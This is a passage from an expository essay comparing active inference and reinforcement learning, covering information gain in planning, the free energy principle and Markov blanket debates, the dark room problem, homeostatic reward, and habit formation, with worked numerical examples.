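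The result depends on how the planner treats its own future knowledge, as these two-step scores show.

| Planner | Cue first | Stay first | Guess first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, expecting to learn nothing | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Reward, expecting to know everything after one step | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Reward, planning over beliefs | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Expected free energy, fixed plans | 2.61 | 3.31 | 4.61 |
| Expected free energy, planning over beliefs | 1.31 | 3.31 | 5.31 |

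A reward maximiser ignores the cue if it assumes either that it will learn nothing or that it will soon know everything. The fourth row adds information gain to the planner that assumes it will learn nothing. Its best fixed plan is to visit the cue twice, because it does not update its beliefs within the plan and so counts the same information twice. Its first step is still right, and it can make a better plan once it has read the cue.

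Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, proved more generally that information gain makes up for part of the reward an agent loses by planning as if it would never learn. The guarantee is modest because Wei's upper limit on the loss grows with the square of the planning horizon, while the amount by which information gain reduces it grows only in proportion to the horizon. The proof also assumes an information gain of at least 2 at every step, far more than the 0.69 the cue offers, so it does not strictly apply to the rat.

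Bayes-adaptive planning applies the method in the third row to an environment whose rules are unknown. The agent includes its beliefs about the rules in the state and plans for how those beliefs will change. It therefore values information by exactly the extra reward it will bring, but the tree of possible actions, observations and belief updates grows exponentially with the depth of the search. Reinforcement learning researchers therefore use methods that need less computation.

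One is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one possible world at random according to its beliefs, then acts as if that world were real. It therefore tries each action with about the same probability that it assigns to that action being the best. The method would fail in the cue example because a rat acting as if the food were on the left would have no use for the cue and would walk straight into the left arm.

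Another method adds an exploration bonus to the reward, usually for actions the agent has rarely tried. This would make the rat visit the cue at first, but only because it was unfamiliar. Some bonuses directly reward information gain. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation* uses the novelty term of expected free energy as its basic reward, adds a penalty for unpredictable transitions, and estimates the result without a learned model of the environment's dynamics. Using the novelty term therefore doesn't distinguish active inference from reinforcement learning.

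Control as inference is more vulnerable than either method. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) showed this with a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among N actions. The agent knows that one action gives a reward of 1 and that all but one of the others give slightly less. The remaining action gives a reward of either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and trying it once would reveal which.

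Regret is the total shortfall from the best possible reward. The ideal agent tries the unknown action at once and has an average regret of 1.5, because half the time it loses 3 on that one try. Thompson sampling has a regret of 2. The regret of soft Q-learning, which follows from control as inference, grows at least in proportion to N. Soft Q-learning considers only the unknown action's average reward, which is 0, and ignores how uncertain that reward is. With 100 actions and a temperature of 1, it would pick the unknown action about once in 270 choices.

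O'Donoghue and colleagues then tested a grid called DeepSea, where the agent falls one row at each step and finds a reward only if it moves right every time, with a small penalty for each of those moves. Thompson sampling coped well with larger grids, but soft Q-learning did not. The results were similar with small neural networks. K-learning, a modified version of control as inference that adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats an action, also did well.

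Critics object that the "posterior" in control as inference is not the agent's real probability that an action is best. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) adds that acting on this posterior can take exponentially long, even in small problems. O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that control-as-inference algorithms can perform extremely well where efficient exploration is not the bottleneck.

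Active inference can fail the same test. Suppose an agent uses these rewards as log preferences and looks one round ahead. The unknown action has an average reward of 0 and an information gain of 0.69, so its expected free energy is −0.69. The familiar action has an expected free energy of −1, which is better because it is lower, so the agent never tries the unknown one. Yet trying it raises the expected total reward whenever more than three rounds remain. The information gain is the same however many rounds remain, and the agent can account for what the information is worth only by planning further ahead.

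### The scale of preferences

In reinforcement learning, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. In active inference, doubling every log preference does, because the information gain stays the same. If the preferences are proportional to exp(λR), where R is reward, then Wei shows that minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising

expected reward + (1/λ) × information gain

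The scale λ therefore acts as an exploration weight. A designer who adds an exploration bonus to a reward function has to choose its size, and a designer of an active inference agent makes the same choice by deciding how sharply to state the agent's preferences. If λ were 0.5 in the one-step cue example, guessing an arm would score 0.81 and staying put would score 1, so the rat would prefer to guess, even though its ranking of the outcomes had not changed.

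Giving information too much weight can distract an agent from its goal. Suppose the rat already knows where the food is, but a radio in a neutral place is playing one of eight equally probable songs, and the rat's model includes the song as a hidden state. Going to the radio carries a penalty of 2 and provides ln 8, or 2.08, of information, so its score is 2 − 2.08 = −0.08. Eating scores 0, and the lower score wins, so the rat goes to the radio. Doubling the strength of the rat's preferences raises the penalty to 4 and the radio's score to 1.92, so the rat chooses the food.

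At the other extreme, *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves that the information term stops mattering as preferences become infinitely sharp. With known transition probabilities and exact inference, an agent that scores fixed plans then maximises reward over only one step, while an agent that plans over its future beliefs maximises it over any finite number of steps. Sophisticated inference, a version of active inference by Friston and colleagues, plans in this second way.

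Active inference measures goals and information in the same units, but this does not determine how much food a given amount of information is worth.

### Does the score follow from free energy minimisation?

The usual argument for expected free energy starts from the free energy principle, according to which living systems minimise free energy. An agent of this kind should expect itself to go on doing so, and should therefore choose plans with low free energy in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley accept this much, but object that it doesn't single out expected free energy. A more natural extension of F keeps the belief that the agent would hold after the observation:

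FEF(u) = E[ ln q(s | o, u) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

They call this the free energy of the future (FEF). It differs from G only in its first term, where G uses the belief before the observation and FEF uses the belief after it, so G = FEF − information gain. With the goal written as a likelihood, FEF penalises information gain, just as F penalises a change of belief. The cue then scores 2.69, staying put 2 and a guess 3.69, so the rat stays put. If the goal remains a prior over observations, the belief terms cancel, and the cue scores 2, staying put 2 and a guess 3. The rat has no reason to prefer the cue in either version.

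FEF is also an upper bound on the expected surprise of future observations under the agent's preferences, so minimising it pushes that surprise down. Expected free energy is normally a lower bound, and an agent can reduce it by collecting information without making preferred observations more probable. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is in expected free energy "by construction". They do not object to using the term, and they propose replacing expected free energy with the divergence between the futures an agent predicts and those it desires, which keeps the term.

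This is a strong objection to the claim that curiosity follows from free energy minimisation alone. Supporters have another derivation, based on the physics of systems that settle into a steady state. But Wei points out that this derivation assumes future actions and observations have matching entropy, and that nobody has shown whether real environments meet that condition.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) keeps variational free energy as the only objective but adds "epistemic priors" to the model, which make informative futures more probable. Minimising variational free energy then means minimising the average expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a penalty for departing from its original model. Unusually, these priors depend on beliefs the agent is still computing.

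Nuijten and colleagues removed this circularity in June 2026, in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*. They proved that adding the epistemic priors is the same as adding these terms to the free energy at each step:

2H(o | s, θ) − H(s′ | s, a) − H(o | s)

where θ stands for the unknown parameters and s′ for the next state. One copy of H(o | s, θ) is the ambiguity. The other copy minus H(o | s) is the negative of the novelty, so the agent lowers its score by learning about θ. The term −H(s′ | s, a) rewards uncertain transitions and turns the cost of outcomes into risk. A full planner also needs the planning correction from the last section, H(a | s).

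The theorem is an exact identity that specifies what must be added to variational free energy to get active inference, but it doesn't show that an agent has to add it. If anything, it supports Millidge and colleagues, since without the extra terms the objective is ordinary marginal inference. The details matter, because the terms in an earlier version of the theorem, from *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025), reduce to H(o | s, θ) − H(s′ | s, a), which includes ambiguity but leaves out novelty.

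### Tests in mazes and grid worlds

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries tested their epistemic priors in a maze much like the rat's. In all 200 episodes, the agent with the priors visited the cue and found the reward. Agents with no correction, or with only the planning correction, never visited the cue, and they found the reward about half the time.

In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) then hid the goal's location in the task with the adjustable control from the last section, where a cautious agent can settle for a reward of 0.33. The agent with epistemic priors succeeded in every episode, and sophisticated inference succeeded in 94 per cent. Ordinary active inference, which scores fixed plans, succeeded in 61 per cent because it visited the cue in only 66 per cent of episodes. They argue from this task that an agent needs both a reason to seek information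 and a way to let later actions depend on what happens.

In a third task, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door while seeing only the squares around it. Agents with and without the epistemic priors both reached the goal in 89 per cent of episodes, but the agent with them took about 31 steps instead of 27. The agent saw the key and door as it moved around, so it had little need to seek information deliberately.

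The June 2026 experiments used three grid worlds with unknown layouts. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice with hidden holes and can switch on a scanner that makes all later observations nearly certain. In RockSample, it can check whether each of three rocks is good before sampling it, or leave for a fixed reward. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan makes its signals more reliable for only one step. Each agent played 1,000 episodes in each world.

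| Corrections | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and transitions | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method, from *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025), recomputes the epistemic priors between rounds of inference. It matched the full method in Frozen Lake, where the scanner permanently reduces ambiguity. It failed in the other two worlds, where checking or scanning helps only by teaching the agent about the layout. In RockSample, only the full method checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7 per cent of the good ones. The transition correction helped only in Wumpus World, where movements could go wrong.

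These ablations show that novelty matters for this family of planners. They show less about the planning correction, because every agent with the information terms also had the correction. The full method is not guaranteed to converge, and the researchers had to tune one of its settings separately for each world.

More importantly for the comparison with reinforcement learning, none of the agents maximised reward while planning for how its beliefs would change. The planners held their beliefs about the layout fixed while they looked ahead, so without an information term they could not foresee that a check would help them choose a rock. Checking raised the agent's earned reward from 1.00 to 4.01. An exact reward maximiser that planned for changes in its beliefs with the same model would therefore earn at least 4.01 on average, and it would check the rocks too.

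## Where do the goals of a self-maintaining organism come from?

The maze model in the last section specified numerically how much the rat preferred food to an empty arm. Nobody supplies a real rat with such numbers or with a reward function, so both explanations must account for why food matters to it. Reinforcement learning researchers usually take the reward as given. Friston and others have tried to derive an organism's preferences from the fact that it stays alive, which is the argument behind the free energy principle.

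### The argument from survival

*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) starts from the premise that an organism can exist only in a limited range of states. A fish has to stay in water, and a rat has to keep its body temperature within a few degrees. Suppose a rat's temperature is normal 99.9 per cent of the time. The surprise of finding it in the normal range is then −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, and the surprise of finding it outside that range is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. The long-run average surprise is the entropy of the rat's states, so an animal that keeps to a few states has a low average surprise.

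Friston and colleagues conclude that an animal must act in ways that keep its surprise low, and propose that it does so by minimising variational free energy. An animal that does this acts as if it expected to be where it can live, and those expectations serve as its preferences.

Later versions of the argument add a boundary called a Markov blanket, made up of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Given the blanket's state, the inside should carry no further information about the outside.

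| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| An organism stays within a limited range of states | Empirical, though later papers build it into the definition of a "thing" |
| Its average surprise is therefore low | Mathematical, if the distribution of its states is stable |
| A blanket separates its inside from its outside | Part of the definition of a "thing", but whether real organisms fit it is an empirical question |
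| Its inside changes, on average, as if it were inferring the outside | A mathematical result whose conditions critics dispute |
| It acts as if it expected to be where it can live | An interpretation of the other steps |

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that much of this is true by definition. Biological theories usually try to explain what things must do in order to exist. Friston and colleagues instead work out what things must do if they exist, and they call the principle "(almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which experiments cannot refute and which does not explain how to throw a ball. In their view, a theory becomes falsifiable when it specifies a generative model for a particular animal.

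Even if every step of the argument holds, low entropy is not enough to determine a rat's goals, since a dead rat in a freezer has a steadier temperature than a live one. The argument works only for the range of states in which a rat is alive, and anyone who specifies that range has already specified what is good for the rat.

### Does a boundary make an organism infer?

The mathematical dispute is about the third and fourth steps. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) pointed out that papers on the principle had defined the blanket in two ways. One definition requires that the inside and the outside do not influence each other directly, while the other requires that they are statistically independent given the blanket. The paper proved that neither definition implies the other.

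Suppose a cat makes a noise outside a rat's burrow. A minute later the cat is still there and the rat's eardrums have stopped vibrating, but its brain retains a memory of the noise. The cat affected the brain only through the ear, yet the state of the brain now carries information about the cat that the present state of the ear does not.

Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the original proof, a system that satisfies both definitions but does not move as the proof requires. They were disputing the claim that agents that minimise free energy must arise wherever there is a Markov blanket. They added that their criticism does not affect models in which a researcher simply assumes that an agent minimises free energy.

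Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accepting some of the points but not that they damaged the principle. They said that it covers only blankets that arise from sparse coupling, where the inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, and admitted that early papers had not made this explicit. They also said that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. They wrote that the principle claims only that one can always read a self-organising system as approximating Bayesian inference, not that the system minimises free energy. This is a much weaker claim than the one that first made the principle attractive as an explanation of behaviour.

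In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) checked the conditions in the simplest suitable systems, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled. The conditions held only in a very narrow range of cases, which required a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have. Aguilera and colleagues also objected to a step that equates a system's average rate of change with the rate of change of its average state. The two differ because the first ignores the system's history. By analogy, a population may maximise fitness on average, but knowing this is little help in predicting what one animal will do next.

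Among the principle's defenders, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) argue in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpreted how surprise and free energy are related. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls Aguilera and colleagues' derivations largely correct, but conjectures that defining the principle over whole paths instead of momentary states would restore its explanatory power. That version might account for the cat, because the eardrum's path includes the noise. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones.

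An October 2026 experiment bears on that last reply. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete for a substrate and die, on a grid with about two million variables. The dependence between the concentration inside a spot and the concentration just outside it was 0.075 nats (a unit of information), which a perfect blanket would reduce to zero. Taking account of the flow of chemicals across the boundary raised the dependence to 0.130, because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so knowing it helps to work out one concentration from the other. Taking account of the concentration at the boundary instead lowered the dependence to 0.061.

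A band of surroundings about as thick as the spot's radius did separate the inside from everything beyond the band. Pearson remarks that this separation would occur in any field with short-range effects and is not evidence of inference. The experiment shows that a blanket need not lie where an organism-like thing appears to end. It doesn't show that large systems lack blankets, because it tested only a few of the possible boundaries.

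Another objection would apply even if the mathematics were sound. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues) distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. The mathematics supports the first kind, but a claim about real boundaries needs extra metaphysical premises and rests mostly on them. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) finds the distinction helpful but too sharp, and proposes a continuum between the two. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes the biological version of the objection. An organism produces and repairs its own membrane, and a blanket can describe the resulting dependencies but can't explain why the membrane exists.

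### A car that expects to reach the top

In 2009, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel also tried to show that an agent can learn to reach a goal without any reward. They used the mountain-car problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has to park high on the right-hand slope, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

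Friston and colleagues described the goal as a desired density, a narrow bell curve over position and velocity centred on the parking place. To produce it, they built a training environment in which an additional force acted on the car, with a strength that depended on the car's position and velocity. They adjusted that dependence until the car's long-run distribution of states came as close as possible to the desired density. The car then backed away from the parking place, gathered speed and settled there without any action by the agent.

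The agent spent 16 trials in the training environment, each 32 time-bins long, unable to act. On every trial, a random push that the agent knew about drove the car away from the goal, and the environment brought it back. The agent observed the car's position and velocity with a little noise. It already had the right form of equation for the car's motion, so it only had to learn the parameters. By the end, these roughly matched those of the training environment, and the agent expected the car to be carried to the goal.

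To test the agent, Friston and colleagues removed the additional force, stopped the learning and switched action on. The agent's model contained no actions. Action only reduced the difference between the motion the agent sensed and the motion it expected. This was enough to send the car up the left slope and then to the parking place, where a small force kept it from sliding back. An unexpected, varying wind made little difference because the agent's action cancelled it.

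The result depended on how confident the agent was in its expectations, which Friston and colleagues call their precision. As they lowered it, the car first rocked back and forth more than it needed to, then kept swinging at the bottom of the valley, and finally gave in to gravity. (They suggested that dopamine might signal precision in the brain.)

The agent never received a reward, but its training amounted to learning from a demonstration. The additional force in training specified an engine setting for every position and velocity, within the same limit that applied to the agent's own actions. Such a rule is a policy, and the experimenters found it by optimising against a goal. The agent then learned what motion the policy produces and reproduced it. A reinforcement learner in the standard problem has to discover the policy for itself. The 16 trials leave out the search that produced the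 training environment, so they can't be compared with the number a reinforcement learner needs.

Friston and colleagues anticipate this objection, acknowledging that one could say "we have done all the hard work". They reply that only the experimenters had desired states in mind, and the agent just had to learn a model. They add that in nature there is no desired density, only the states that an animal can frequent. Their reply describes the trained agent accurately, but it doesn't explain how an animal comes to expect the right things. Parents may carry a young mammal to food until it expects to be fed. A newly hatched turtle has no such training environment, so its expectations would have to be largely innate.

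### The dark room

It seems that an animal that wants only to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston et al. (2009) reported that their friends and colleagues always raised this objection. Friston et al. agreed that this was a nice description of going to bed, but said that the animal could not avoid surprise this way indefinitely, because dehydration or low blood sugar would eventually lead to surprising states.

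Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, argued that hunger alone doesn't explain why an agent would leave an empty room, since hunger there is perfectly predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's prediction of what would happen if he stayed: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If an agent cares only about the accuracy of its predictions, it has no reason to leave as long as it predicts its death accurately.

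The usual reply to the dark-room problem is that surprise is always relative to an organism's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* attributes the model's expectations to natural selection and learning, and says the problem rests on a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a human does not expect to spend long in the dark, although a bat might.

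Suppose a rat's preference prior gives being fed a probability of 0.9 and being hungry 0.1. If the rat stays in the room, it will certainly be hungry, and its surprise will be −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If it leaves, it has an even chance of food and its average surprise is 1.20, so it leaves. But if its prior came from long experience of the room and gave hunger a probability of 0.99, staying would bring a surprise of 0.01 and leaving an average of 2.31, so the rat would stay and starve. The reply succeeds only if the prior favours being fed, and the aim of minimising surprise does not determine what the prior should be.

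A second reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) in *Curious Inferences*, is that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term will explore. It explores for the information gain described in the last section, and a fully explored room provides none. Sun and Firestone object that nobody has said how long the long term is. They also point out that people replay favourite songs that can teach them nothing more, and that a terminally ill patient may take one last exciting trip with little time left to use what it teaches.

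Their main worry is that the first reply can explain anything. On that reply, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. They compare this explanation to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky had answered that such a claim is either false or so flexible that it explains nothing.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark respond in *Controlled Optimism* that the expectations are constrained. An organism has deep-set optimistic predictions, such as adequate glucose even during a famine, which keep it looking for food. Once a researcher has specified the organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error, so the theory makes testable claims. This is a fair answer to the charge of triviality if the researcher fixes the expectations before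 seeing the behaviour, but Chomsky's complaint would apply to expectations listed afterwards.

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a thermostat and a drip that supplies exactly what the body needs. Every bodily prediction comes true there, but most people would still want to leave. They also argue that a prediction counts as optimistic only if it matches what the agent wants, so calling predictions optimistic brings desires back into the explanation. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* dismisses the dark-room problem but also objects to the word "optimistic", because an agent that expects to sit in the dark would fulfil its expectations by doing so, which is not optimistic.

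### Expecting and wanting

The dark room problem is an instance of a broader objection, that expecting something is different from wanting it. A thirsty person who predicts that they are drinking, but is not, can remove the prediction error either by drinking or by changing the prediction. Changing the prediction is often easier, so Sun and Firestone ask why anyone would bother to find water.

Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that an expectation works as a goal or as a belief depending on how precise it is relative to the senses. Suppose an animal expects a glucose level of 5 and senses a level of 3. If its expectation is nine times as precise as its senses, its combined estimate is 4.8. That leaves a large error of 1.8 between the estimate and the sensed level, which the animal acts to remove, so the expectation works as a goal. If the expectation is only a ninth as precise as the same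 senses, the estimate falls to 3.2. Little error is left to act on, so the expectation works as a belief. In their example, a child who sees herself as a maths whiz and discovers that she is not that good turns something like a goal into something like a belief.

This explains how one kind of state could do both jobs, but it also implies that the animal with the strong goal believes its glucose is 4.8 when its senses indicate 3. The animal therefore underestimates its need for food more as that need grows. Hunger strikes are another difficulty for fixed predictions, because people on hunger strike still feel hungry but revise their predictions about eating. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that social or ideological expectations have the higher precision in such cases. This is possible, but without an independent measure of precision it only redescribes the behaviour.

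Pessimism is even harder to explain. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much at a party may ask friends to watch them. If predictions fulfil themselves, this one should make the person drink more instead. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a related criticism in his 2023 essay *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He argues that systems that regulate a variable or learn from reward are easier to understand in those terms than as systems that fulfil their own predictions.

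The objection is strongest against agents like the 2009 car, whose single model of motion contains both its forecast and its goal. The agents in the last section have a forecast and a separate preference prior. Such an agent can give heavy drinking a probability of 0.8 in its forecast and 0.05 in its preferences, and choose the plan that involves the watchful friends. It can also know exactly how hungry it is. So active inference can represent pessimism, but it does so by keeping something much like a belief apart from something much like a desire. Defenders who claim to have replaced belief and desire with a single state can't rely on this solution.

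### Reward as the relief of a need

Reinforcement learning can explain the same behaviour with a reward that depends on the state of the body. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a theory of this kind in 2014, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Each bodily variable hᵢ, such as glucose or temperature, has a set point hᵢ*. The animal's drive is its distance from all the set points together:

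D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

where H is the list of bodily variables, and n and m determine how fast the drive grows and how different needs combine. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

With a single variable, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A rat that is 4 units of energy short has a drive of 16. A pellet that supplies 2 units reduces the drive to 4, so the reward is 12. For a rat that is 2 units short, the same pellet gives a reward of 4. For a rat at its set point, the reward is −4, because the pellet takes it 2 units past that point. The value of food therefore changes with hunger while the reward function stays the same.

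Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem is that an animal which maximises this reward also keeps its body as stable as it can, as long as it discounts the future. To see why, add up the discounted rewards. Each drive appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change its present drive, D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering the drives that follow. If the rat that is 4 units short eats two pellets in a row, it gets rewards of 12 and 4. With γ at 0.9, these are worth 15.6 if it starts at once and 14.04 if it waits one step. Without discounting, the total is 16 either way, so the rat gains nothing by starting sooner. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is one reason animals discount rewards.

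Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains why an agent would leave an ordinary dark room, because its drive rises there and every reward is negative. The theory does no better than active inference in the Homeostatic Room, where the drive is zero and leaving can only increase it. A homeostatic learner stays there unless it has some further motive, such as an exploration bonus, whereas an active inference agent can leave to gain information.

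Otherwise the two accounts of bodily needs are very close. Both take the set point as given. If an active inference agent's preference prior is a bell curve of the right width around the set point, the penalty for each outcome is the squared deficit, which is the drive in the example, plus a constant. Active inference penalises the level of the drive, while the homeostatic theory rewards reductions in it. By the theorem, the two favour the same behaviour if the agents discount and plan in the same way and ignore information gain.

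### What evolution has to supply

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a more general case for reward in *Reward is enough* (2021). They propose that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving to maximise reward in a complex environment. For example, a squirrel that maximises its food has to recognise nuts, plan, and remember where it buried them. They argue that maximising even an arbitrary reward, such as one for collecting round pebbles, could require a wide range of abilities.

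An agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles would also have reason to stay alive, because it must be alive to collect them. But it could not learn this from its own death, so it would have to discover in some safer way that food matters. An animal that finds hunger unpleasant and sweetness pleasant from birth has a great advantage. The hypothesis is about what follows once there is a reward, which has to come from evolution or a designer.

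In the homeostatic theory, evolution has to supply the set points, the sensors that measure the body and the weight of each need. It also has to supply a way to estimate what food will do to the body, because digestion is slow and an animal must judge a meal long before its glucose rises. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that taste provides this estimate, which would explain why food delivered straight to the stomach is less rewarding. The estimate can fail when circumstances change, as with saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

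In active inference, evolution similarly has to supply the preference prior, and in agents like the car it also has to set the precision that makes an expectation resist evidence. Researchers who build artificial agents have to choose the preferences too, although *Prior preferences in active inference agents* observes that they have given this choice hardly any attention. When they test active inference in ordinary reinforcement learning environments, they often treat the environment's reward signal as the observation the agent prefers. The paper compared four ways of setting the preferences in a small grid world. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall, but they learned less about how their actions changed the world.

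The free energy principle was meant to make this choice unnecessary, because it identifies an organism's preferences with the states in which one typically finds it. But animals typically spend some time in states that are bad for them. Suppose wild rats are hungry 30 per cent of the time, and a rat takes that frequency as its preference prior. If it can always tell whether it is hungry, a plan that leaves it hungry 30 per cent of the time matches the prior perfectly and has an expected free energy of 0. A plan that keeps it fed all the time scores 0.36, which is worse. To want food every day, the rat needs a prior in which hunger is rarer than it was in its ancestors' lives, and natural selection would have to produce that prior just as it produces a set point or a taste for sugar.

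## Can a learned state-action mapping do the work of a model?

In the first section, a rat with a stored value for pressing a lever kept pressing after its food had gone bad, while a rat with a model stopped at once. This example suggests that a stored mapping from states to actions is quick but rigid, and that flexible behaviour requires a model. But in experiments with artificial agents, training with rewards has sometimes produced mappings that carry out something like inference.

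### Storing the answer to an inference

The rat in the second section ran several cycles of inference at a junction before choosing to turn left. If it met the same junction every day, it could save effort by remembering the answer. Machine learning researchers call computing each answer afresh "iterative inference". They call training a function to output the answers "amortised inference", because the computation used in training is spread over all the later uses.

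Suppose an agent in state s chooses an action a from a distribution q(a | s; θ) with parameters θ. An iterative method searches for the best θ for the current state. An amortised method sets θ = f(s; φ) and adjusts φ in advance so that f does well on average over a set of training cases. To act, the agent then evaluates f once.

*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020) classifies reinforcement learning methods by whether their inference is iterative or amortised, and by whether they infer a plan or a policy.

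| | Iterative | Amortised |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Methods that repeatedly improve a sequence of actions for the present state | Almost unexplored |
| Policy | Methods that fit a temporary policy around the present state | Q-learning and policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly to raise reward |

Q-learning belongs in this table because soft Q-values are the logarithms of the backward messages in control as inference. An agent can compute these messages by working back from the end of the task, or it can train a function to output them for any state and action, which is a soft form of Q-learning. On this view, even a model-free agent's stored value is the answer to an inference problem.

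Millidge and colleagues found that most existing iterative methods were model-based planners and most existing amortised methods were model-free learners. This pairing isn't necessary, because an amortised method can learn from a model, as the rat did when it replayed imaginary presses overnight to train a stored value.

A mapping that takes only the state as input is tied to the goal it was learned for. Suppose a rat has learned to turn left for food, and one day it is thirsty and the water is on the right. A rat that infers its actions can condition on water instead of food and turn right at once, but the learned mapping still produces a left turn. A mapping can handle both cases if it also takes the goal as an input and its training covered both goals or others similar enough.

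Millidge and colleagues suggest combining the methods. An agent could start from its stored answer and refine it by iteration only where that answer is likely to be poor. They also compare amortised plans to fixed action patterns, the stereotyped movement sequences that the ethologist Konrad Lorenz studied in animals.

### How active inference forms habits

Scoring every possible plan soon takes a lot of computation, so active inference agents can also use stored answers. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* describes a habit as amortised selection, a learned mapping from each state to the best expected action. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, had shown how an agent could learn such a mapping by observing its own behaviour.

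They simulated a rat in a maze like the one in the third section, with two possible reward arms and a cue, and allowed it two moves. The rat could choose one of ten plans or a habit, which specified the next state for each state regardless of when the rat reached it. After each trial, the rat updated its counts of the transitions it had made and the options it had selected.

The agent treats its plans and its habit as competing explanations of its own behaviour. A plan's transition probabilities cover many things the rat could have done, whereas the habit's cover only what it usually does. For example, if the rat is at the cue after one move, the plan allows that it started either there or in the centre, but under the habit it almost certainly came from the centre. The habit therefore explains the rat's experience better, and its probability rises until the rat follows it routinely.

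Friston and colleagues then devalued the reward by making a neutral outcome the preferred one. When they did this after 16 trials, before the habit had fully formed, the rat changed its behaviour immediately, without first sampling the devalued reward. When they did this at trial 48, the habit persisted to the end of the simulation at trial 64, and each repetition strengthened it.

A Q-learner also keeps responding after devaluation, but its habit weakens as it tastes the worthless pellets and lowers the action's stored value. The simulated rat had no stored value to lower, and repeating the habit added to the counts that supported it. Two agents could therefore both fail a devaluation test but behave differently once they had tasted the food again.

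The habit was inefficient in another way. The reward stayed in the same arm throughout, and a rat without the habit option learned to skip the cue and go straight to the reward. The rat with the habit kept checking the cue, because it had learned the habit while it was still unsure where the reward was.

*Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* describes a simpler method, in which the agent stores its scores for plans and skips the planning. It works only if the agent knows the transition probabilities, its preferences stay fixed, it visits each state exactly once, and one of its plans could serve as a habit. Devaluation changes the agent's preferences, so it violates the second condition.

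These simulations show that active inference can accommodate habits, though Friston and colleagues built the capacity to form them into the agent. They call habit formation an inevitable consequence of giving the agent the hypothesis that habits suffice.

### Beliefs or models?

Friston and colleagues concluded more broadly that the distinction between model-based and model-free choice matters less than the one between belief-based and belief-free choice. A belief-free agent selects actions based only on the state of the world, while a belief-based agent also considers how sure it is about that state.

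Their example is an owl hunting a field mouse. The belief-free rule is to fly straight to the mouse from wherever the owl is, which works only if the owl knows where the mouse is. Otherwise, it should first fly to a vantage point and look. The mouse may be in the same place in both cases, so no mapping from the state of the world to an action can determine when the owl should look.

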